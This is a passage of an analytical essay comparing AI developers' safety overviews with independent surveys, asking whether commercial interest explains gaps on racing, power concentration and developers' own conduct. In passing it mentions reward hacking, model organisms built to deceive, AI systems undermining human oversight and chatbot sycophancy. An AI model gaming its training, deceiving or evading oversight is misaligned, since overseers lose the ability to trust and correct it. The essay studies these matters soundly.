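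Overviews don't strictly bind anyone. Shah and colleagues describe their paper as a research agenda that they expect to change. But some of them do the research themselves, and they can point to Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as where the company applies the strategy against misuse. OpenAI has no comparable framework for putting a wealth fund into practice. If passed into law, Amodei's proposals could have more force than any overview, because they would bind engineers even if their company stopped agreeing with them. Until then, they are requests to government.

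OpenAI's national security principles come closer to joining policy and engineering. The company plans to carry them out through contract restrictions, specifications of how its models should behave and, for some risky uses, technical tools such as audit logs and classifiers that detect misuse. So a policy document can affect technical work if the company writes it to do so.

The wealth fund shows how easily a company can leave out its own contribution. In its April paper, OpenAI says that policymakers and AI companies should work out together how to provide the fund's initial money. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, notes that Sam Altman had proposed elsewhere that companies above a certain valuation pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. In July, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed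 a Financial Times report that Altman was floating the idea of leading AI companies giving 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds. Readers could learn from either figure what OpenAI might have to give up, but they can't learn this from the April paper.

### Where the defence works

The case for a narrow overview is most convincing for inequality and job losses. The likely remedies are taxes and benefits, which elected governments should decide on. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published proposals, and a technical overview could reasonably refer readers to those.

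Racing is harder to separate from the technical plan. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, so they concentrate on safety methods that a company could quickly add to its current training process. They accept that some slower approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. The time available depends partly on how fast developers, including Google DeepMind, choose to go. An overview could leave the politics of the race to others and still explain which methods its authors would prefer if they had more time.

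The case for a narrow overview justifies leaving out concentration of power in governments better than it justifies leaving out concentration of power in AI developers. Writing rules on government surveillance is a job for legislatures. But controlling who inside a developer can direct its models is partly a matter of computer security, which Google DeepMind's paper already discusses at length.

The reasons for keeping an overview narrow do little to justify leaving out the company's own conduct. A developer can describe its incentives, and what would happen if a safety team objected to a launch, without creating an institution or settling a political dispute. Outsiders can't supply most of that information.

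The appeal to public debate counts against the developers on the question of whether to build AGI at all. Shah and colleagues leave society to judge which borderline harms are severe, but they use their own account of AGI's benefits to reject the option of not building it. If society should judge the harms, it should also have a say in whether the benefits are worth the risk.

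## The case that commercial interest shapes what is left out

The defence of a narrow overview does little to explain why developers write so little about themselves. Critics argue that a company has good reason to study risks whose remedies improve its product and to pass over risks that come from its business. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) make a version of this argument in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, writing that companies' occasional disclosures about risk concentrate almost entirely on malicious users and ignore profit-driven uses that may do as much harm.

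Commercial interest could plausibly shape what these overviews leave out. A model that reliably does what people ask is safer and sells better. Good security stops criminals from stealing a model's weights, which are among the company's most valuable property. But delaying a release or making a chatbot less absorbing would usually cost the company money.

Commercial interest can make an overview lopsided even when its authors are honest. Managers decide which teams to fund, and the teams then write about what they know. This explanation is hard to test, because a team that lacked expertise for reasons unrelated to commercial interest might write much the same document.

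Some of the remedies in the overviews would also make products worse. Shah and colleagues want more research on design choices that improve safety but sacrifice something else, such as having an AI system check with its user before any important and irreversible action. They are less keen on removing dangerous capabilities from a model. Nobody yet knows how to do this well, and they warn that it may damage useful applications too much to be practical.

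### What the overviews say about the business

Developers write about their release schedules more than any other part of their business, mostly because they regard gradual release as a safety measure. Shah and colleagues recommend releasing AI in stages, with monitoring, incident reporting and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws). OpenAI makes a similar case for iterative deployment, and Anthropic's 2023 overview describes how the company held back the first version of Claude.

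Whether a release schedule is safe also depends on who can stop a launch. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

Products designed to hold people's attention get much less discussion. Google DeepMind's paper lists AI companions that distract people from real relationships, but it counts this as a structural risk, for which no single agent is at fault. That is only partly right. A rival might well offer a more absorbing companion, but each developer decides how much to design its own product to keep people talking.

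The harm may not look like misalignment either. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute said that in cases of psychosis and suicide linked to chatbots, alignment is arguably working "too well", because the model goes along with whatever the user wants. These cases are also a growing legal problem for developers. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that eight American state attorneys general had sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors.

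The overviews also give investors little attention. OpenAI's 2025 overview omits the cap on investors' returns that the company had explained in 2023, and Matuschak had already noticed that Anthropic's overview doesn't mention its funders. Google DeepMind belongs to Google and doesn't need to attract its own investors, but no heading in its paper concerns what Google wants from it.

Shah and colleagues write that premature rules "can often backfire". Critics could easily read this as self-serving, since any company that faces regulation has an interest in the argument. But Shah and colleagues apply it only to ordinary risks, not to severe harms, so they are not arguing against all early regulation of AGI.

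Airline deregulation is a poor example. The 1978 US law removed government control over fares and routes, while the Federal Aviation Administration went on regulating safety. This suggests that lifting economic controls need not make flying more dangerous if a regulator still enforces safety rules, but it does not show that safety rules can come too early. Either self-interest or haste could explain the choice of example.

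### What company researchers publish

Thousands of research papers allow a broader test than the few overviews do. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and the rest from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

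The researchers used titles and abstracts to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories, with help from an OpenAI language model. Companies produced 383 of the papers and universities 795. Company researchers concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias had come to be done almost entirely at universities.

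Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for keywords related to high-stakes uses and effects of AI after release, such as misinformation, persuasion, breaches of copyright, and the use of AI in medicine and finance. They found matches in only 4% of company papers and only 6% of university papers. These are shares of all papers on generative AI, most of which are not about safety, so they do not show how safety researchers divide their time.

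The small gap suggests that commercial interest is not the whole explanation. University researchers generally don't sell chatbots, yet they also rarely wrote about these risks. But the totals hide large differences between subjects. The table gives the study's counts, which credit each institution with a share of a paper based on how many of its authors work there. The rates are those counts divided by each group's total output, 3,578 papers for the universities and 1,527 for the companies.

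| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Effects on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

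Companies published on accuracy, which covers hallucinations (a model making things up) and coding errors, at twice the universities' rate. Customers notice both problems and fixing them improves the product, so we would expect companies to study them if commercial interest shapes their research. Excluding accuracy, the gap widens to roughly 3% for companies and 5% for universities. Companies published on misinformation at only about a third of the universities' rate.

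Other rows fit the commercial explanation less well. It predicts that companies will avoid studying how their products flatter, persuade or hook people, but the two groups' rates for effects on behaviour were about the same. The rates for audits and disclosure were also close.

These numbers are too small to prove much, and the keywords are crude. The behaviour category includes reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task properly. Developers have good reason to fix reward hacking, so including it may hide a lower rate of company research on persuasion. Strauss and colleagues also found that no behaviour paper from either group covered addiction or people's relationships with chatbots.

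Universities are also an imperfect comparison group, because academics and company researchers may both publish very little on a topic for different reasons. An academic who wants to study addiction to chatbots may have no data, since companies hold the usage logs, while a company researcher has the data but may have little encouragement to publish.

University researchers may also follow the companies' lead. The company papers in the sample had about 120,000 citations, while the university papers had 79,000, even though there were many more of them.

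Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk, which emphasises unlikely but catastrophic futures and treats the model itself as the source of danger. They argue that this philosophy spread through company research and eventually into universities, including Berkeley and Stanford, which would help explain why the two groups look so similar. The philosophy has little to do with profit, since researchers who hold it are studying what they think matters most. The study measured topics rather than motives, so it does not show how much each cause contributed.

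It also could not count research that companies do not publish. Delaney and colleagues had tried to allow for this in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They collected 61 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They then considered what incentive a company would have to pursue each line of research, whether or not it had published any. They looked at effects on the company's reputation, regulatory burdens, and how far the research could make its AI systems more useful.

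Delaney and colleagues named three categories that had few or no papers and in which they did not expect companies' incentives to grow:

- Multi-agent safety deals with the risks from many AI systems interacting.
- Model organisms of misalignment are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, so that they can study it.
- Safety by design means building AI systems in ways that make them safe from the start.

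All three appeared in developers' plans within a year. Anthropic's research recommendations of January 2025 include interactions among AI agents. Shah and colleagues propose stress tests that can produce model organisms, and they include a section on safer design patterns. They also think formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check how a system behaves, are worth pursuing, but as a long-term investment outside their main approach.

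A subject's inclusion in a plan does not show how much research followed, so the forecast about effort may still prove right. But it suggests that companies don't choose subjects only for their usefulness to the product. The three categories are also limited to technical work. IAPS covered only research on large-scale misuse and accidents, so it could not have found that companies neglected research on their own lobbying or the race between them.

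### How outside reviewers rate company conduct

The AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct as well as their research. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the index's fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six domains. They also sent the companies a survey, which five answered.

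Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domain scores. An A is worth 4.0 and an F 0.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
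| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
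| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three companies with the fullest safety overviews also have the three highest scores, so publishing an overview does not seem to replace other safety work. But the reviewers saw a gap between what leaders say and what their companies do. They contrasted Hassabis's public statements with the behaviour of Google, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". They criticised OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53 and for backtracking on legislation in Illinois within a month. They judged Anthropic's engagement with policy generally positive.

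The reviewers also objected to OpenAI's connection with Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). According to Hashim and Irwin, it launched with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and aimed to discourage AI regulation. Brockman's donation is not the same as one from OpenAI, but it shows why readers might want a developer to explain its political interests. The super PAC launched in 2025, after that spring's overviews, so its absence from them is not evidence of concealment.

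Promises to pause are a better test, because a company gives up little until it has to keep them. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the panel called this "moving the goalposts".

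Sabina Nong, who led the gathering of evidence for the index, told Krishan (2026) in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that an earlier version of Anthropic's framework promised a unilateral pause once models crossed certain thresholds. She said the company would now consider a pause only if its competitors also paused. We would expect this if commercial interest were shaping the framework, since the promises weakened as the capabilities grew. A company could reply that pausing alone would only give the lead to a less careful rival.

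A business decision, such as selling to the military, can move a harm outside an overview's categories. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind's definition of misuse depends on the developer's intent, so harm from a military use that the developer has agreed to is not misuse. It is not necessarily misalignment either.

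The reviewers raised a reported link between Anthropic's technology and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use would not have violated the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Anthropic had earlier refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, which is evidence against a purely commercial explanation.

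The index has limits as evidence about motives. The Future of Life Institute publishes it to counter competitive pressures that "may reward profits over safety", so the index is based on the belief that incentives are a problem. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, which puts companies that disagree with that policy at a disadvantage. The grades also depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. But readers can see the retreat on pausing without relying on the grades, by comparing successive versions of the companies' frameworks.

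A commenter on Google DeepMind's paper, who had read mainly its extended abstract, was happy with the plan. But the commenter thought that leaders' reluctance to do moderately costly things held back safety at the company more than any lack of good plans or good work by the safety team, and later said the same of Anthropic. This is an outsider's opinion, given without evidence. If the commenter is right, adding the missing subjects to the overview would achieve little by itself, because leaders might still be unwilling to carry out the plan.

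### Alexander's reply to the charge of insincerity

Some critics go further and say the companies' warnings about catastrophe are themselves a commercial tactic. Scott Alexander's blog post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) describes three versions of this charge. In one, companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful. In another, they want to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. In the most popular version, they hope for regulation that only a few large, well-connected companies could survive.

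Alexander replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites Grace and colleagues' survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He also points to people who gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

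Alexander's second argument is that company leaders held these views before they had companies. In October 2013, Amodei was debating the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and he did not work in technology. Alexander's third argument is that the supposed plots would be very stupid.

The first two arguments are strong evidence that the warnings are sincere. They also suggest that part of what the overviews contain can be explained without a commercial motive. The companies may write so much about misalignment because their founders were already preoccupied with it.

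They do not settle whether commercial interest shapes the omissions. A person can sincerely fear misalignment and still prefer not to write about investors. Beliefs held in 2013 also do not explain the lack of attention to racing, because some of the same people were worried about racing too. Alexander quotes a 2017 interview in which Amodei, then at OpenAI, hoped that organisations working on AI could be made to cooperate on safety as their number grew.

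Alexander's own history includes an example of commercial interest at work. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested to executives that OpenAI might avert a catastrophic arms race by building a coalition of AI developers, which would eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. This is one participant's recollection, but it describes a sincere proposal to prevent a race that met a commercial objection inside the company.

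### How to tell interest from expertise

If developers leave out subjects because they lack expertise, they should rarely leave out those they know more about than anyone else. A developer knows how it decides on launches, and it has the best data on how its chatbots affect heavy users. Omitting these subjects is therefore better evidence of commercial interest than omitting inequality, which outside economists may understand better. It is not proof, because protecting users' privacy can be a good reason to withhold some of the data.

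Comparing companies with different sources of income would also help test whether commercial interest shapes what they publish. A developer that depends on consumers' attention has more to lose from research on addictive design than one that sells mainly to businesses. If commercial interest matters, the first should publish less of this research than its staff's skills would predict. Strauss and colleagues do not break down their counts of high-stakes research by company, but other researchers could repeat the counts with that breakdown.

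Researchers who change jobs provide another comparison, because they take their expertise with them. If they begin to write about a company's incentives only after leaving it, lack of knowledge was probably not the reason for their earlier silence. Agreements like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign complicate this test, because they can keep former employees silent. The Future of Life Institute reported that Meta was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

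The most direct evidence would come from inside the companies. Early drafts of an overview could show whether a manager or lawyer cut passages about engagement or investors. Lawsuits such as the one over ChatGPT and minors could reveal internal research, because courts can order companies to hand over documents. If the documents showed that staff had studied a harm and executives had kept the results private, expertise would no longer be a good explanation for the omission. If they showed that nobody had thought to study the harm, the next question would be whether anyone had ever asked for the money to do so.

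## Whether independent surveys cover more

Academics who survey AI safety usually have no commercial product to promote or defend. If their surveys omit the same subjects as developers' overviews, the type of document probably explains the gaps better than the employer does. If the surveys cover those subjects, commercial interest becomes a more likely cause. Strauss and colleagues' counts of research papers provide some evidence, but a single paper normally deals with one problem, while writing a survey requires deciding what belongs to the whole field.

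A fair comparison has to match documents by purpose. Google DeepMind's paper is a technical plan, and almost any technical plan would look narrow beside a general survey of what could go wrong with AI. A university has no frontier models to release, so the question about the author company's own conduct has to become, for independent surveys, whether they cover how developers behave. That subject is more comfortable for an outsider than for a developer.

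### Technical surveys

The closest academic counterpart to Google DeepMind's paper is *AI Alignment* (2023, revised February 2024), a survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues. Most of them worked at Peking University, and others at universities in Britain, the United States and Hong Kong. They divide the field into forward alignment, which means training AI systems to behave as people intend, and backward alignment, which means checking whether the training worked and governing the systems accordingly. They give governance about five pages, compared with about 36 on technical methods.

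Those five pages include much that Google DeepMind's paper leaves out. Ji and colleagues warn that unchecked market competition and geopolitical rivalry could bring advanced AI into use too early. They suggest international and industry-wide agreements as remedies. They also worry about monopolies and about a few people in the technology sector making most of the decisions. They describe publishing models' weights for anyone to use as one possible counterweight, but note that anyone could then retrain a model to do harm. They discuss outside audits of the companies as well as their models.

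Their discussion of structural risk includes the 2010 flash crash, when interactions between automated trading programs helped to briefly wipe out trillions in market value. They use it to argue for research on cooperation between AI systems.

The survey covers some of these subjects only briefly. It gives decisions in the technology sector, for instance, just a couple of sentences. But its main text is about 60 pages long, much shorter than Google DeepMind's, so a technical document evidently has room for these subjects even if its authors can't solve the problems.

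*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), by Anwar, Krueger and colleagues, also comes from authors at universities and research institutes. They pose more than 200 research questions and identify 18 challenges, which they sort into scientific understanding of language models, development and deployment methods, and sociotechnical problems, which arise when the technology interacts with people and institutions. Like Ji and colleagues, they treat social problems as part of the field.

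*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is narrower, although far more people worked on it. More than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed a draft list of research priorities at a conference held by Singapore in April 2025. The published version covers how to assess the risks of AI systems, how to develop trustworthy ones and how to control them after deployment. It excludes research on policy, but stresses that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient. A short part at the end covers research on helping economic and security institutions adapt to AI.

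This document is only partly independent of the developers. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part as individuals. The organisers also drew on research agendas from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, along with academic ones, so the document may share some of the companies' limits.

But company influence does not easily explain why the document excludes policy. Malo Bourgon of MIRI also contributed, yet MIRI's main proposal, to wait before building superintelligence, was outside the document's scope.

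The search for agreement is a more likely reason. Song and colleagues highlight "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors could share without losing much. They compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety. Companies and governments looking for such common ground will agree much more easily on testing methods than on a limit to how fast anyone may build.

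Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) again puts policy research out of scope. Its steering committee included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. The document makes societal resilience a separate main area because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Most of this area is about preparing for misuse and malfunctions, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and sharing incident reports, so it broadens the range of remedies more than the range of risks. The document comes closest to covering structural risk when it discusses groups of interacting AI agents, which get a section on infrastructure and institutions and a chapter in a companion report.

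The 2026 edition also covers harms caused directly by the companies' products. It calls for research on sycophancy, in which a model affirms a user's harmful beliefs, and for real-world trials of how chatbots affect mental health, rolled out gradually like clinical trials. The developers' overviews contain little about such harms. Staff from several companies that sell chatbots contributed to the 2026 edition, which suggests that company researchers are sometimes willing to address the subject.

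Its summary is also fairly blunt about developers' conduct, arguing that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. A survey can evidently leave policy out of scope and still explain why technical work may fail without it.

### Surveys of AI risk in general

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, divides AI risks in much the same way as Google DeepMind's paper did two years later. The table lists its four sources of risk next to the closest areas in Google DeepMind's scheme.

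| Hendrycks and colleagues | Type of cause they assign | Nearest area in Google DeepMind's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Misuse |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | Misalignment |
| Organisational risks | Accidental | Mistakes |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Structural risks |

The match is loose in the last two rows. Google DeepMind defines a mistake by what the AI system knows, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues trace accidents to the organisations that develop AI as well as to the complexity of the systems. The structural category in Hendrycks and colleagues covers competitive pressure to deploy AI unsafely, even though this is in nobody's interest. They write that all four sources of risk warrant intervention, while Google DeepMind sets aside the two areas that correspond to racing and organisational failure. Hendrycks and colleagues had already covered both subjects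 using a similar division of risk, so Google DeepMind's division did not force it to omit them.

In *TASRA*, written at Berkeley, Critch and Russell (2023) observed that most research papers on societal-scale and existential risks had focused on the misalignment of a single advanced AI system. Their observation gives some support to the view that the whole field was narrow. Their own taxonomy is based on accountability, classifying risks by whose actions lead to them, whether those people act as one, and whether they act deliberately.

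These questions easily cover the case that Google DeepMind's definitions miss, in which leaders use their own company's AI to harm others. The leaders are the actors, they are unified, and the harm is deliberate. But in a race, the actors are not unified. A taxonomy that starts from accountability readily includes the developer among the people who might be responsible.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) covers a much larger sample. The researchers work mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, and none lists a frontier developer as an employer. By March 2026 they had collected 74 documents that classify AI risks and extracted 1,725 risks from them. They sort these risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, including the centralisation of power and competitive dynamics between developers or states.

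Even documents written to classify risks cover, on average, only eight of the 24 subdomains, and the most comprehensive covers 20.

More than three quarters of the documents discuss the safety and failures of AI systems, and a similar share discuss socioeconomic and environmental harm. This suggests that authors who set out to list risks usually look beyond misuse and misalignment. The socioeconomic and environmental domain includes racing and concentration of power, but also job quality and the energy use of data centres, so its share doesn't show how many documents discuss racing or power. Risks from interactions between AI agents appear in only 7% of the documents, and the welfare of AI systems in 3%.

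Slattery and colleagues also classified the risks by cause. They attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, and classed the rest as ambiguous or as arising from interactions between people and AI. They note that existing taxonomies rarely develop a theory of such interactions. If so, independent writers have also had trouble with structural risk, though they often mention its effects.

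### A government-backed report that also narrowed

The best-known independent survey is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues. The British government commissioned it and the UK AI Security Institute provides its secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but the writing team had full discretion over the content.

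The report groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its chapter on systemic risks covers the labour market and human autonomy. Under autonomy it discusses AI companions, some of which have tens of millions of users, and the possibility that chatbots worsen existing mental illness. It cites OpenAI's own data, in which about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people by the report's conversion, showed signs consistent with an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. It also notes that researchers have too little access to data on real conversations, so outsiders covering this subject still depend on what the companies release.

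A chapter on why AI risks are hard to manage covers racing. A developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, and countries can face a similar choice between speed and safety. Even without a race, the chapter explains, developers may invest too little in safety because many of the harms fall on other people. Companies also keep important information to themselves, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security, but this can conceal questionable practices such as training on unlicensed data. The chapter describes responses including mandatory disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Neither Google DeepMind's overview nor OpenAI's 2025 overview contains a comparable account of developers' incentives.

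The report is narrower on other subjects. Its section on loss of control covers AI systems that actively undermine human oversight. A footnote excludes passive loss of control, in which people gradually come to rely on AI for important decisions, and points to a partial discussion under human autonomy. Google DeepMind's paper also excludes a similar gradual loss of control.

Each edition of the international AI safety report has given less attention to concentration of power. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warned that AI could centralise decisions in a few companies more than ever before, and that a few companies or governments might use it for manipulation and control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) kept a section on market concentration, which noted that a few large technology companies could gain a lot of power over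 how AI is developed and used. The 2026 edition has no such section. It still warns that many services rely on a few models, but mainly because a fault in one model could affect every service that relies on it.

In his foreword, Bengio attributes the narrower scope to extensive consultation. The 2026 edition focuses on "emerging risks", meaning those at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves broader concerns to other efforts such as a United Nations panel. A note on the change lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the topics the previous edition covered, but doesn't mention market concentration. In another foreword, an Indian minister still describes the report as reviewing concentration of power.

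Nothing in the report suggests that companies asked for this change. Its coverage of power narrowed much as that of OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents had between 2023 and 2025, even though the report is independent and not tied to a product.

### How the surveys compare

The next table applies the three levels of coverage to six surveys. A survey counts as treating a matter if it analyses the problem and describes a response, even if others proposed the response. "No section" means the contents list has no heading for the matter, though a long report may still mention it in passing. The row for Hendrycks and colleagues is based on their four categories, which are not enough to determine the coverage of the two matters marked "not coded". Anwar and colleagues' survey and Critch and Russell's taxonomy are used here only to show how each divides the subject.

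| Survey | Structural risk | Racing | Concentration of power | Developers' conduct | Whether to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, 2023 | treated | treated | treated | treated | named |
| Song and colleagues, 2025 | named | named | no section | named | no section |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | treated, mainly for AI agents | named | no section | treated | no section |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | treated | treated | not coded | treated | not coded |
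| Slattery and colleagues, 2026 version | named | named | named | named | absent |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | treated | treated | named | treated | no section |

Several codes could have been assigned differently. Ji and colleagues count as treating concentration of power mainly because they discuss open release as a way to spread it, and a stricter reader would call that "named". Song and colleagues barely touch on developers' conduct, but they want evaluators to keep test materials secure so that developers can't game the results. The repository is rarely coded above "named" because it catalogues risks rather than responses.

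### Whether any survey asks if development should continue

Ji and colleagues come closest, reporting that many researchers have proposed pausing the development of advanced AI to gain time for safety research, risk assessment and regulation. Some of these proposals would pause all sufficiently advanced systems, while others would pause particular kinds of model only if they failed certain tests. Ji and colleagues count responsible scaling policies, such as Anthropic's, among the conditional pauses. But they don't weigh the arguments for and against pausing, or say what evidence would justify it.

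Both editions of the Singapore Consensus exclude the question along with the rest of policy. They also assume that development will continue, since their stated purpose is for safety research to help people "embrace AI with confidence" and to leave as much room as possible for innovation.

The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, but it could still set out the arguments on each side of the question. It does this for open-weight models, describing the benefits for research and the danger that nobody can recall a model after its release. The section on jobs even mentions proposals to pace the deployment of AI so that workers have time to adapt.

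Its discussion of the future has a similar gap. The report considers it plausible that progress will slow or level off before 2030, and offers shortages of data or energy as possible causes. It doesn't mention a deliberate decision to slow down, which could have the same effect. Its conclusion accepts that choices by developers and governments will shape what happens, so the ban on recommendations only partly explains the omission.

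Slattery and colleagues catalogue risks, so their work doesn't naturally cover the decision about whether to build. They do point out that 62% of the risks in their database occur after deployment and only 13% before it, and they warn that too much attention to deployed systems may hide threats from development itself. They also hope a clearer account of the risks will speed up beneficial uses of AI.

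Independent surveys differ surprisingly little from developers' overviews in how they cover the option of not building AGI. Google DeepMind's paper at least names the option, and Anthropic's 2023 overview goes further than any of the coded surveys by giving a condition for it.

### Employer or kind of document

The government-backed surveys don't cover concentrated power or whether to build AGI much more than the developers' overviews do, which suggests that the employer isn't the main reason for the gaps. Ji and colleagues' survey is also technical, but unlike Google DeepMind's paper, it spends a handful of pages on racing, power and developers' conduct. The technical subject therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason either.

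A third explanation fits the comparison better, which is that coverage depends on the task the authors chose or accepted from others. The narrowest documents, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic's Alignment Science team and a conference in Singapore, all have explicit limits on their scope. OpenAI and Anthropic covered more in 2023, when they were explaining their whole strategy.

Commercial interest may still affect what a document leaves out, because somebody has to choose the document's task. Governments and conference organisers may narrow the task to win agreement or to avoid repeating another panel's work. A company can have equally ordinary reasons, but it can also commission a technical plan to avoid awkward questions about its business. The finished documents would look much the same whichever reason applied.

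Writers' employers seem to affect coverage of developers' conduct more than coverage of other topics. Most of the surveys in the table discuss that conduct at some length, while Google DeepMind's overview and Anthropic's 2025 list do not discuss their own companies' conduct. Some difference is to be expected, since people find it easier to criticise other organisations. A stricter test would be whether academics are as frank about their own funders and careers as they are about developers.

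The surveys are also less separate from one another than the table implies. Stephen Casper worked on both editions of the Singapore Consensus, the International AI Safety Report 2026 and the AI Risk Repository. Stuart Russell co-wrote *TASRA*, helped to plan both Singapore documents and was a senior adviser to the international report. Bengio chaired that report and helped to lead the work in Singapore. Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng, two of Ji's co-authors, also contributed to the Singapore Consensus. Some people moved between the surveys and the companies. The 2025 Singapore document lists Dan Hendrycks under xAI, and the 2026 edition lists him under the Center for AI Safety. Agreement among these documents may partly reflect the habits of a small group.

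The documents' dates also complicate the comparison. Ji and colleagues' survey, the broadest of the technical ones, first appeared in 2023, when the developers' overviews were also broad. The Singapore documents come from 2025 and 2026, after those overviews had narrowed. The whole field may have become more specialised, in companies and universities alike. A technical survey from 2025 or later, by academics who had no company co-authors and chose their own scope, would be better evidence of whether the narrowing is specific to companies than any of the documents compared here.

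## Whether a developer can act on structural risks

The defence of a narrow overview relies heavily on the claim that developers can do little about harms nobody intends. How true that is depends on the harm. Google DeepMind's paper, by Shah and colleagues, gives eight examples of structural risk, at the level of the individual, society and the world. The table lists them in the paper's order. The last column, added here, gives a rough idea of what a developer could change alone.

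| Level | Harm | What a developer could change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | AI entertainment and companions distract people from more genuine pursuits and relationships | How hard its products try to hold attention |
| Individual | AI does so much of people's work that they lose their sense of achievement | Very little |
| Individual | AI generates most information, so people no longer know what to trust | Labels on what its own models produce |
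| Societal | AI takes over political and economic responsibilities until people gradually lose control | How far its own products leave decisions to people |
| Societal | Misinformation and inequality strain democracies, while AI surveillance helps dictatorships to last | Which customers it serves, and for what |
| Societal | Everyone asks the same AI assistant for moral advice, which locks in present values | How its assistant answers moral questions |
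| Societal | AI systems may be conscious, which would raise questions about how to treat them | How it treats its own models |
| Global | Deniable attacks become easier, which upsets the balance between attack and defence | Its safeguards against misuse |

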